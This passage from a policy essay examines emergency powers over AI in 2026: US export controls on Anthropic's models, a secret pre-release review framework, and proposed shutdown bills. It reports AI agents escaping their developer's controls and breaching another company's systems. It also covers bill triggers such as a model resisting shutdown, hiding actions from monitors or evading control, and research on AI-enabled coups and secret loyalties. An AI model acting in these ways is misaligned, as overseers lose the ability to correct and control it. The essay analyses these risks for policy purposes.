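Voters may also support an emergency for years because they think it works. On 26 March 2022 gangs in El Salvador killed 62 people. The next morning the legislature declared a 30-day emergency, which it had renewed more than forty times by the end of 2025. The emergency suspends the right to a lawyer on arrest and lets police hold people for 15 days, instead of three, before a judge sees them. Police have arrested more than 80,000 people. The official murder rate fell from above 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to about 2 in 2024. Much of that fall came before the emergency, and the government's figures leave out some deaths, but few Salvadorans doubt that the streets became safer.

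President Nayib Bukele won re-election in February 2024 with more than 80% of the vote, so El Salvador has lost no collective control if that means voters getting what they want. The case against that view begins in May 2021, ten months before the emergency, when Bukele's party dismissed the constitutional judges and replaced them with its own choices. The new judges ruled that he could stand again, although lawyers had long read the constitution as forbidding a second consecutive term. In July 2025 legislators abolished the term limit.

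So in El Salvador the weakening of democracy came first, an order of events that Lührmann and Rooney's figures cannot rule out. That weakening also left detainees with few independent judges to appeal to. Bukele has acknowledged that the government freed about 8,000 innocent people, and many of them had spent months in prison.

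## The US government's control of AI model releases in 2026

Hungary and El Salvador declared their emergencies in public, which gave legislators, judges and voters something to oppose. In June 2026 the US government took two AI models off the market worldwide without any public declaration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the demands in a private letter to Anthropic and withdrew them 18 days later. Whether the episode supports the ratchet thesis depends on how much control over model releases the government kept after that.

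### Mythos and the executive order of 2 June

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic itself set the first limits on who could use such a model. It did not put the model on general sale, but gave access to eleven partners, among them Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

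Officials argued for weeks over how restrictive the government's response should be. On 2 June Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the NSA uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They may also help officials choose those partners.

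Participation is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned its clients that the order's review periods and lists of trusted partners could become expectations that companies would find risky to ignore. The warning deserves some weight because the firm gave it before the government had pressured anyone.

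### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while only a small group of vetted organisations could use Mythos 5. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks.

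Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get an individual licence before giving either model to any foreign person, wherever that person was, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, and it switched off both models for everyone that night.

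Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all releases of new frontier models. Anthropic later found in tests that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Officials said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

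Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, was responsible for that evaluation. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards before and after it improved them and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a great deal to lose, so its summary is not neutral, but the government did not include its own evidence in the letter.

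### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the export control bureau confidentially notify a single company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before publishing a wider rule. The department can issue them quickly because few people have to approve them. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler told the committee that they do not have to sign off on these letters, and that no interagency review had taken place.

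The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a regulation about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China. The Act, a permanent statute that replaced the repeatedly lapsing export law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but it found no precedent for turning a rule about listed countries into a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

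It is harder to say whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Canada uses Fable 5, they send a prompt and get a reply over the internet, but the model itself stays on Anthropic's or a cloud company's computers. Export rules can also apply inside the United States, where showing controlled source code to a foreigner counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The law on AI models has to be pieced together from older cases like this one.

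| What the foreign person gets | Does it count as an export? |
|---|---|
| Controlled source code, the instructions that programmers write | Yes, even inside the United States |
| Object code, the version a computer runs, inside the United States | No |
| Use of software over the internet, with no transfer of code | No, according to bureau opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 |
| A model's weights | Probably |
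| A model's replies to prompts | Disputed; the June letter required a licence |

The government's best argument concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If foreigners can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access resembles a transfer of technology. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a skilled engineer can also work backwards from object code to source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner object code inside the United States as an export. Under a 2016 rule, a technology does not count as released just because someone could access it.

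Rozenshtein, who analysed the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic, has suggested another route, in which a single reply could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This avoids the question of whether access is a release, since the user plainly receives the reply. However, Lutnick's letter covered the two models as a whole and did not identify any such replies or items.

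The text of the rules therefore favors the case against the government. A bill pending in Congress would let the bureau regulate remote access, and its sponsors would have had less reason to write it if the bureau clearly had that power already. Two House members from each party wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for his legal basis, his evidence and the name of whoever would decide to restore access. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 statute sets out for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

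On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the letter. The government withdrew the controls a week later, before the court decided the case. American judges often dismiss a case once the dispute is over. If that happens here, the department will be able to make the same claim about another company, which would have to obey or file a new lawsuit.

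### What Anthropic agreed to

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports, citing a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had made three commitments to Lutnick. The company would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The agreement that ended the restrictions was wider in one respect than the original letter imposing them, because it included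 future models as well as named ones.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government testers early access to models that push the frontier in areas related to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release. It also promised dedicated staff, a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Anthropic had already been letting the government test models before release for nearly two years. The company also asked for the rules to be written into strong regulation that binds every frontier developer equally.

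### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch a model of similar ability. Two White House offices asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

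OpenAI agreed and launched the limited preview on 26 June, but objected publicly, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. The company said its partners were organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers first. This difference matters because a company that only reports its customers to the government still chooses them itself.

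CAISI tested the model over the next two weeks, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. GPT-5.6 became available to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government. A White House official denied this, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "No such permission is required or granted." The official cited the June order and said that companies alone decide when to release their models. This is legally correct, apart from the export letter, but harder to reconcile with what happened, because OpenAI had wanted an open launch in June and waited until officials were satisfied.

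### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August they presented it to leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). The White House did not publish the framework. The order classifies the hacking tests but not the framework, and a White House official told Axios that unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

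Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people who attended the briefings. The framework covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a secure environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

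The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This exclusion keeps a large part of the industry outside the government's reach and weakens the idea that officials wanted as much control as possible. It also leaves a gap in the security case for the framework, since nobody can withdraw an open model once people have copied it.

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government may reasonably review dangerous models before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), she objects to the secrecy, which she thinks could turn White House discretion into the permanent way of governing frontier AI. Export rules show that secrecy is not necessary. For decades the government published the strength of encryption that needed a licence, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified.

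De Mooy also asks what happens if officials have not finished after 30 days, which the order does not settle. She wants the model to be released automatically unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. This would work like a sunset clause, because officials would have to act to prolong a restriction. For now, a company that has agreed to cooperate has to decide for itself whether to release a model against the government's wishes.

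Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had been largely absent from the preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan a release around them, while a smaller company without access cannot tell how close its next model is to the threshold and may not find out until an official contacts it.

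### Releases from September to December

There is no known later case like that of Fable 5. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September and limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 came later in the autumn and was available to paying users and through the main cloud services, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

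In October Anthropic replaced its small circle of cybersecurity partners with a larger programme, in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, all including Mythos 5.1. In late June Lutnick had kept the list of who could use Mythos 5. Under the October programme, Anthropic seems closer to choosing its own customers, although it may still consult the government about them.

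On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. The vice president presented the two as reflecting a preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The August framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who had seen it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

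### The argument over de facto licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, had already argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now licenses frontier models in practice, though no law requires a licence. He writes that no single measure amounts to licensing but that together they do, because officials decide which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. Companies go along because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

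Kessler's testimony supports Conner's argument better than anything in Conner's own article. Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that ignored the June order's procedure, and that developers now knew this. An official responsible for export controls thus described them as the reason to join a voluntary scheme. Baker saw the same kind of leverage in the Defense Production Act, but the 2018 export law, unlike that act, has no expiry date.

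Conner also worries that secret criteria could be abused. A president could give his own party's campaign early access to a powerful model and deny it to the opposition, or hold back one company while its competitor went ahead. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but he fears that outsiders would be unable to tell. He cites the administration's separate fight with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of Claude as a reason not to trust the administration.

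Several facts count against calling this a ratchet. The danger was real by Anthropic's own account, since the company had said in April that such models could make cyberattacks far more frequent and destructive. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, the quickest reversal of any major power in these cases. Congress passed no new law. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, concluded that the models' return restored the situation that existed before the government stepped in. Even Conner concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too.

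The letter of 12 June cannot fully explain OpenAI's caution. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Fable 5 went offline. The source also said the government had stepped in because the model was as capable as Mythos, not because official policy had become tougher.

Bove is right about who could use Fable 5 on 1 July, but not about how the next model would reach the public. Before April, the government tested some models by agreement and had not asked an American company to hold one back. By August, the leading companies had accepted a review before release. Part of that change came from the order of 2 June and would probably have happened without the letter. The letter also showed that refusing could harm a company's business. Anthropic may already have refused once. According to Bove, Politico reported that officials had asked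 the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

Earlier federal controls on AI do not form a ratchet. Trump cancelled Joe Biden's reporting rule in January 2025, and four months later his administration announced that it would rescind a Biden rule limiting exports of advanced chips and model weights. The controls of 2026 were stricter than either rule, but they started from almost nothing, after a new danger had appeared and under a president who had campaigned against such rules, so powers left over from an earlier crisis do not explain them. If there is a ratchet, it began in April 2026.

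### Size, scope and authority

Size, scope and authority changed by very different amounts between the spring and the end of the year.

| | Early 2026 | 12–30 June | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | CAISI tests some models by agreement | Little change | Little visible growth; companies supply staff and computing power |
| Scope | Companies decide when to release models and to whom | Officials decide who may use two models | Officials review leading closed models before release, if companies agree |
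| Authority | The 2018 export law, not yet used on a model's replies | The government requires a licence from one company | No licence requirement; Lutnick has reserved the right to bring it back |

The state hardly grew. The export control bureau asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, but the money would cover its work on every kind of export. Higgs's warning about conscription applies here in a small way, because when Anthropic gives the government engineers, computing power and intelligence reports, the government gains capacity that never appears in its budget.

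The scope of government grew, and most of the growth outlasted the June controls. Companies used to decide for themselves when to release a model and who could use it early, and officials now take part in both decisions. Because companies participate voluntarily, this part of the expansion could shrink quickly if they stopped cooperating or a new president lost interest. It could also last for years without a vote to renew it.

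Congress granted no new authority in 2026, but whether the government expanded its own depends on the disputed question of whether the 2018 law already covered a model's replies. If it did, the government only used a standby power for the first time. If it did not, the department claimed a power that Congress had never given it, and stopped using it before a court could rule on the matter. In that case, the closest comparison here is the NSA's secret reading of section 215, which also stretched an existing statute without a vote but lasted for years rather than 18 days.

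It is less clear than critics suggest that the episode reduced collective control. In April a single company decided who could use the most capable hacking tool yet built, and voters had no say. Moving part of that decision to an elected government could have given the public more control, but the public would first need to know the rules. At present the president's officials and a handful of large companies know them, while most legislators do not. Congress had a larger role in 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act came out of a public debate and created a committee of eighteen legislators to oversee atomic secrets.

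### What six months can settle

The dates, the terms of the letters and the return of the models are well documented. Outsiders do not know whether the government has since delayed or changed any other model, because a company that negotiates in private has no reason to announce a delay or change. Within days of the June order, De Mooy writes, the administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

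The releases since September are weaker evidence against de facto licensing than they seem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of models would come out with no visible delay under de facto licensing, because companies satisfy officials beforehand, and that 98% would without any government control. Three releases in a row would then show no visible delay 73% of the time under licensing and 94% of the time without it. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would lower the chance of licensing only from 50% to 44%.

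A refusal would be much more informative. If a leading company declined a review and released its model without consequences, the framework would be as voluntary as the White House says. If the government responded with a second "is informed" letter, Conner would be right. Neither had happened publicly by early December, and companies that expect a letter have good reason not to refuse.

Congress could find out sooner. Conner urged it to hold hearings on the export controls and the GPT-5.6 preview, in the next Congress if not in this one. Democrats will control both houses from January and will be able to subpoena the framework.

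## Proposed emergency powers over AI and who would hold them

The export controls of June 2026 relied on a law that Congress passed in 2018, before companies sold access to frontier models. Four proposals for powers that would apply to AI directly emerged between July and October 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also a House bill, would give the commerce secretary a similar power. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would have Congress itself pause the development of advanced AI and create an agency to regulate it. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would leave the decision to a judge.

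The Kill Switch and Sanders–Casar bills reached Congress after OpenAI disclosed in July that AI agents it was testing had escaped its controls and broken into another company's systems.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | An incident that has already happened | No limit | Petition to the secretary, or a federal appeals court |
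| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing in the department, then a federal court |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress for the pause, then a new agency | None; the pause starts with the law | Pause until the agency has rules in place; permanent ban on superintelligence | – |
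| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the government's request | Nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act | – | A court decides from the start |

### Shutdown orders from Homeland Security

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company running them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a system from answering or shut it down completely. The homeland security secretary could order a company to take any of these steps after finding that a serious incident had occurred, as long as the order was proportionate.

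The bill's triggers are broader than the risk to human life or the economy described in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026). A system could trigger an order through unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. It could also trigger one without causing any harm, by interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding a capability or an action from its monitors, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

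None of these count if they happen during structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the July breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it. The House text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that the incident drew attention to the bill but did not shape it.

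A shutdown order would have no expiry date, and the secretary would have no duty to lift it once the danger passed. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and no reply within five days would count as a refusal. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the order would stay in force unless the court intervened. Congress would receive a report but have no vote. The order would not meet Rossiter's conditions for how emergency powers should end.

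Each year, Homeland Security would also update, by regulation, the definitions of the companies and systems the law covers. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed dollar threshold would soon miss capable systems. But annual updates would let the department widen its own power. By contrast, Congress had to pass a law each time it broadened the meaning of "national defense" in the Defense Production Act.

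Lieu also sponsors the bill that would require presidents to get Congress's approval for a nuclear first strike. His AI bill requires no such vote. The difference is defensible because an AI shutdown, unlike a nuclear strike, can be reversed, but that does not explain why Congress should have no say in whether a shutdown continues for a year.

### Forty-five days at the Commerce Department

Under the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the commerce secretary could restrict a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if no incident had happened. The bill defines that risk by how many casualties or how much damage a single incident could cause. The danger must come from a model that helps someone make a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. An order could cover a model's development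 and internal use as well as its release, so it could apply to unreleased models like the one in the July breach.

An order would go through several steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary decides that there is no time.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, show the company the evidence and carry the burden of justifying the order.
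3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue it, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
4. The secretary can renew the final order for further periods of up to 90 days, as often as needed, but must make a new finding each time from the facts as they then stand.

These rules are much tighter than those in the Kill Switch Act, but the secretary would still control most of the process. The secretary could choose the hearing officer. No court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on a constitutional claim. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, a standard that usually favours the government.

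Under the FRONTIER Act, an episode as short as the June controls on Anthropic could end before any judge was allowed to consider whether the secretary had been right. It would still have been more open than the June controls, because the secretary would have had to tell the company the basis for the order and send Congress a copy within three days. The public might not have learned as much, since the bill requires the secretary to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions but not a provisional order that lapses.

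The bill would also take power away from the executive by making these orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the company could sue. Of the three bills in Congress, only this one clearly closes off older powers as it creates a new one. But the clause covers only restrictions imposed for that reason. An official who restricted a model to keep it from foreign spies could argue that the clause did not apply, and Commerce based the June letter on export law.

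The bill would also move power from the states to Washington. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Representative Lori Trahan lists recent laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of the state rules the bill would displace. Peacock and Wiseman saw the same shift towards central government in wartime Britain. By November Trahan had proposed a change that would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu had said he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling.

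The FRONTIER Act would create a standby power, in the sense used for earlier cases, because its authority to issue temporary orders would not expire.

### Anthropic's draft and the judge

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators in confidence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

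Anthropic's draft bill has almost the same harm threshold as the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains. The government would have to win its case before the company had to stop, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the company has to obey first and contest the order afterward.

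Safety advocates reacted angrily. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Hashim sees the draft as a sign that the company put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Anthropic told Politico that the draft reflected proposals it had promoted since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company later called the wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

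Anthropic has an obvious interest in making shutdowns difficult, and it is the only company that has been through one. Its draft would prevent another shutdown like June's if it closed off other legal routes, but it would do little against a company that had convinced itself its model was safe. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, so the draft may protect companies less than critics fear.

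### Sanders's emergency and the president's

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would give officials less discretion at the start than any of the other proposals. Congress would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The Act would also permanently ban superintelligence, which the summary defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Companies that broke the rules would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

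Officials would gain discretion later. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of banned systems, and it would probably have to decide how broad a "broad range" is. The pause would end when the agency decided its own rules were ready, so it could extend the pause indefinitely, without a formal declaration, by never finishing them.

On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". The speech changed no law, and only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). No vote followed, and the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers and he will again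 lead a Senate committee that can hold hearings. If Congress passes the bill, Donald Trump could still veto it.

Sanders is trying to mobilize the public but has no legal power to act on his own. The president could declare an AI emergency without persuading anyone, although the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 requires a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, which would be hard to apply to a model built in California. He might not need a declaration, since the commerce secretary restricted Anthropic's models in June with a private letter. Because officials who have legal power can use it without mobilizing anyone, a crisis could expand their control while the public knew little about it.

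### Why AI might make a ratchet harder to reverse

Some people who worry about AI make a stronger claim than the ordinary ratchet thesis. They argue that emergency control over AI would remove the pressures that have often forced governments to give power back. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI crisis calls for fast action by a central authority.
2. Fast central action gathers AI models, chips and expertise under the control of a few people.
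3. Advanced AI lets those people govern with less help from everyone else.
4. A government that needs other people less is under less pressure to give up its emergency powers.

If all four premises hold, emergency power over AI would be harder to take back than earlier emergency powers. Someone can accept the need for speed and still reject the other three.

Some AI accidents would leave little time to respond. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Someone has to detect it, someone needs the authority to stop it, and cloud companies have to cooperate. But a developer can often act faster than a government. Anthropic took its models offline on the night the June letter arrived, and officials did not have to access its servers. The case for central authority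 is strongest when a developer refuses to act or when several companies have to act together.

Governments may also see a need for speed where there is none. Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, uses the term "stomp reflex" for the habit of reaching for emergency powers whenever a threat appears. He and Carla Zoe Cremer argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that people who study human extinction must count the dangers of the exceptional measures meant to prevent it. The harm from almost any measure can look small next to extinction, and the people making that comparison are a small and unrepresentative group. The pandemic gives these concerns some support, since governments' violations of democratic standards do not seem to have saved lives.

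Cremer and Kemp's warning means that when a statute uses the word "imminent", someone other than the person invoking it needs to check whether the threat is imminent. The warning does not show that the danger is small, because a threat can be real while the chosen response is excessive, as may be the case with the June controls.

If the homeland security secretary shuts down an AI system, the government gains no chips, engineers or capabilities, and nobody can use the system until it is restored. The premise that mobilizing against a threat concentrates control therefore fits a government takeover of AI companies, or a single national project, much better than it fits a kill switch.

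A power that looks like a veto could in practice give the government sole access to the most capable model in the country. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order may restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons", and risks from the lawful activity of the federal government do not count as catastrophic. A secretary could therefore close a model to the public and leave federal agencies free to use it. The act does not require this, and a secretary might have good reasons for it, such as letting the government repair software flaws before criminals found them.

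*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that even dictators have always needed other people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their work, a small group could seize or keep power without persuading them. The paper identifies three ways this could happen. AI systems could be loyal to one leader rather than to the law, they could have secret loyalties, or a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities that help with a coup.

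Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each of whom has a 90% chance of complying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is only 12%. If AI systems that always comply replace 17 of them, leaving three people who can refuse, the chance rises to 73%. Real officials influence each other and leaders choose loyal ones, so the chance that all 20 officials comply would be higher than 12%. Replacing officials with AI systems would still make full compliance more likely, as long as the AI systems obey.

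That last condition is uncertain. Developers could train models to refuse unlawful orders, and Anthropic's contract limits on military use show that a supplier can still say no. The Pentagon's dispute with the company also shows that when AI replaces officials, dependence shifts to the few people who train the models and run the data centres. A government could remove that obstacle too by taking over a developer. The premise is still a forecast, since nobody has yet carried out a coup this way.

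Governments have given up emergency powers because businesses wanted their railways back, voters resented rationing, judges ruled against a president, or a contractor revealed a secret surveillance programme. AI would weaken some of these pressures more than others. A programme run by fewer people has fewer potential whistleblowers. A government that earns large revenues from AI would depend less on taxpayers, which would weaken the limits on spending that Peacock and Wiseman described. Court rulings and elections would matter only while the people and systems enforcing them obeyed.

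AI could also help those who check the executive. A model could now do much of the searching that Senate staff did by hand in 1973 to list the president's emergency powers. Legislators, journalists and opposition parties could use AI to monitor how officials used their powers, if they had access to it. The argument therefore works best when access is very unequal. Retrenchment weakens if only the executive has the most capable models, but the balance could stay much as it is if its critics have similar ones.

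The premises are most persuasive for a national project that would both control frontier models and have exclusive use of them. They are much weaker for a temporary shutdown order. The three bills in Congress would mostly authorize such orders, so their main risk is the more familiar one that later officials will put a standby power to new uses.

### One project, a few companies or a pause

The clearest proposal for putting AI under one authority is a single government-backed project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Supporters often compare it to the Manhattan Project. Forethought examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging the leading companies would end the race between them, which might leave more time for safety work, but it could also intensify the race with China. The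 effect on security is unclear because a single project could afford better defences but would also be a more valuable target.

Forethought's main objection to a single AI project is that it would concentrate power. Several companies can check each other, and customers, staff and governments can turn from one to another. A single project would remove those alternatives. The merger would also be hard to undo, since the separate teams, products and data centres would no longer exist. The researchers tentatively opposed centralizing for these reasons. The slow opening of atomic energy to private companies after 1946 also suggests that centralized control is hard to reverse.

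The most serious reply is that doing nothing also concentrates power. Senator Sanders, quoted in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that humanity's future cannot be "left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Voters can remove a president and a legislature can repeal a statute, but neither can vote out the head of a private company. The Forethought paper on coups supports Sanders because it treats both company leaders and heads of government as people who could use AI to seize power.

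This reply justifies public control over AI without showing that emergency powers are the right form of it. An ordinary law with published rules, an independent regulator and appeals to the courts would also take decisions away from companies. But such a law takes time, and legislators have to write it before the crisis. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. If an accident happened first, the choice might be between emergency action by the executive and no action.

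A pause could do more than either a takeover or inaction to disperse power. Suppose the leading company is a year ahead of its competitors, and every company stops training models above a certain size for a year. The leader keeps its best model but cannot use it to build a better one, while the others can study published research, improve their products and train smaller models. The leader's advantage would probably shrink. The public and legislators would also have a year to learn what existing models can do, which would let more people take part in later decisions.

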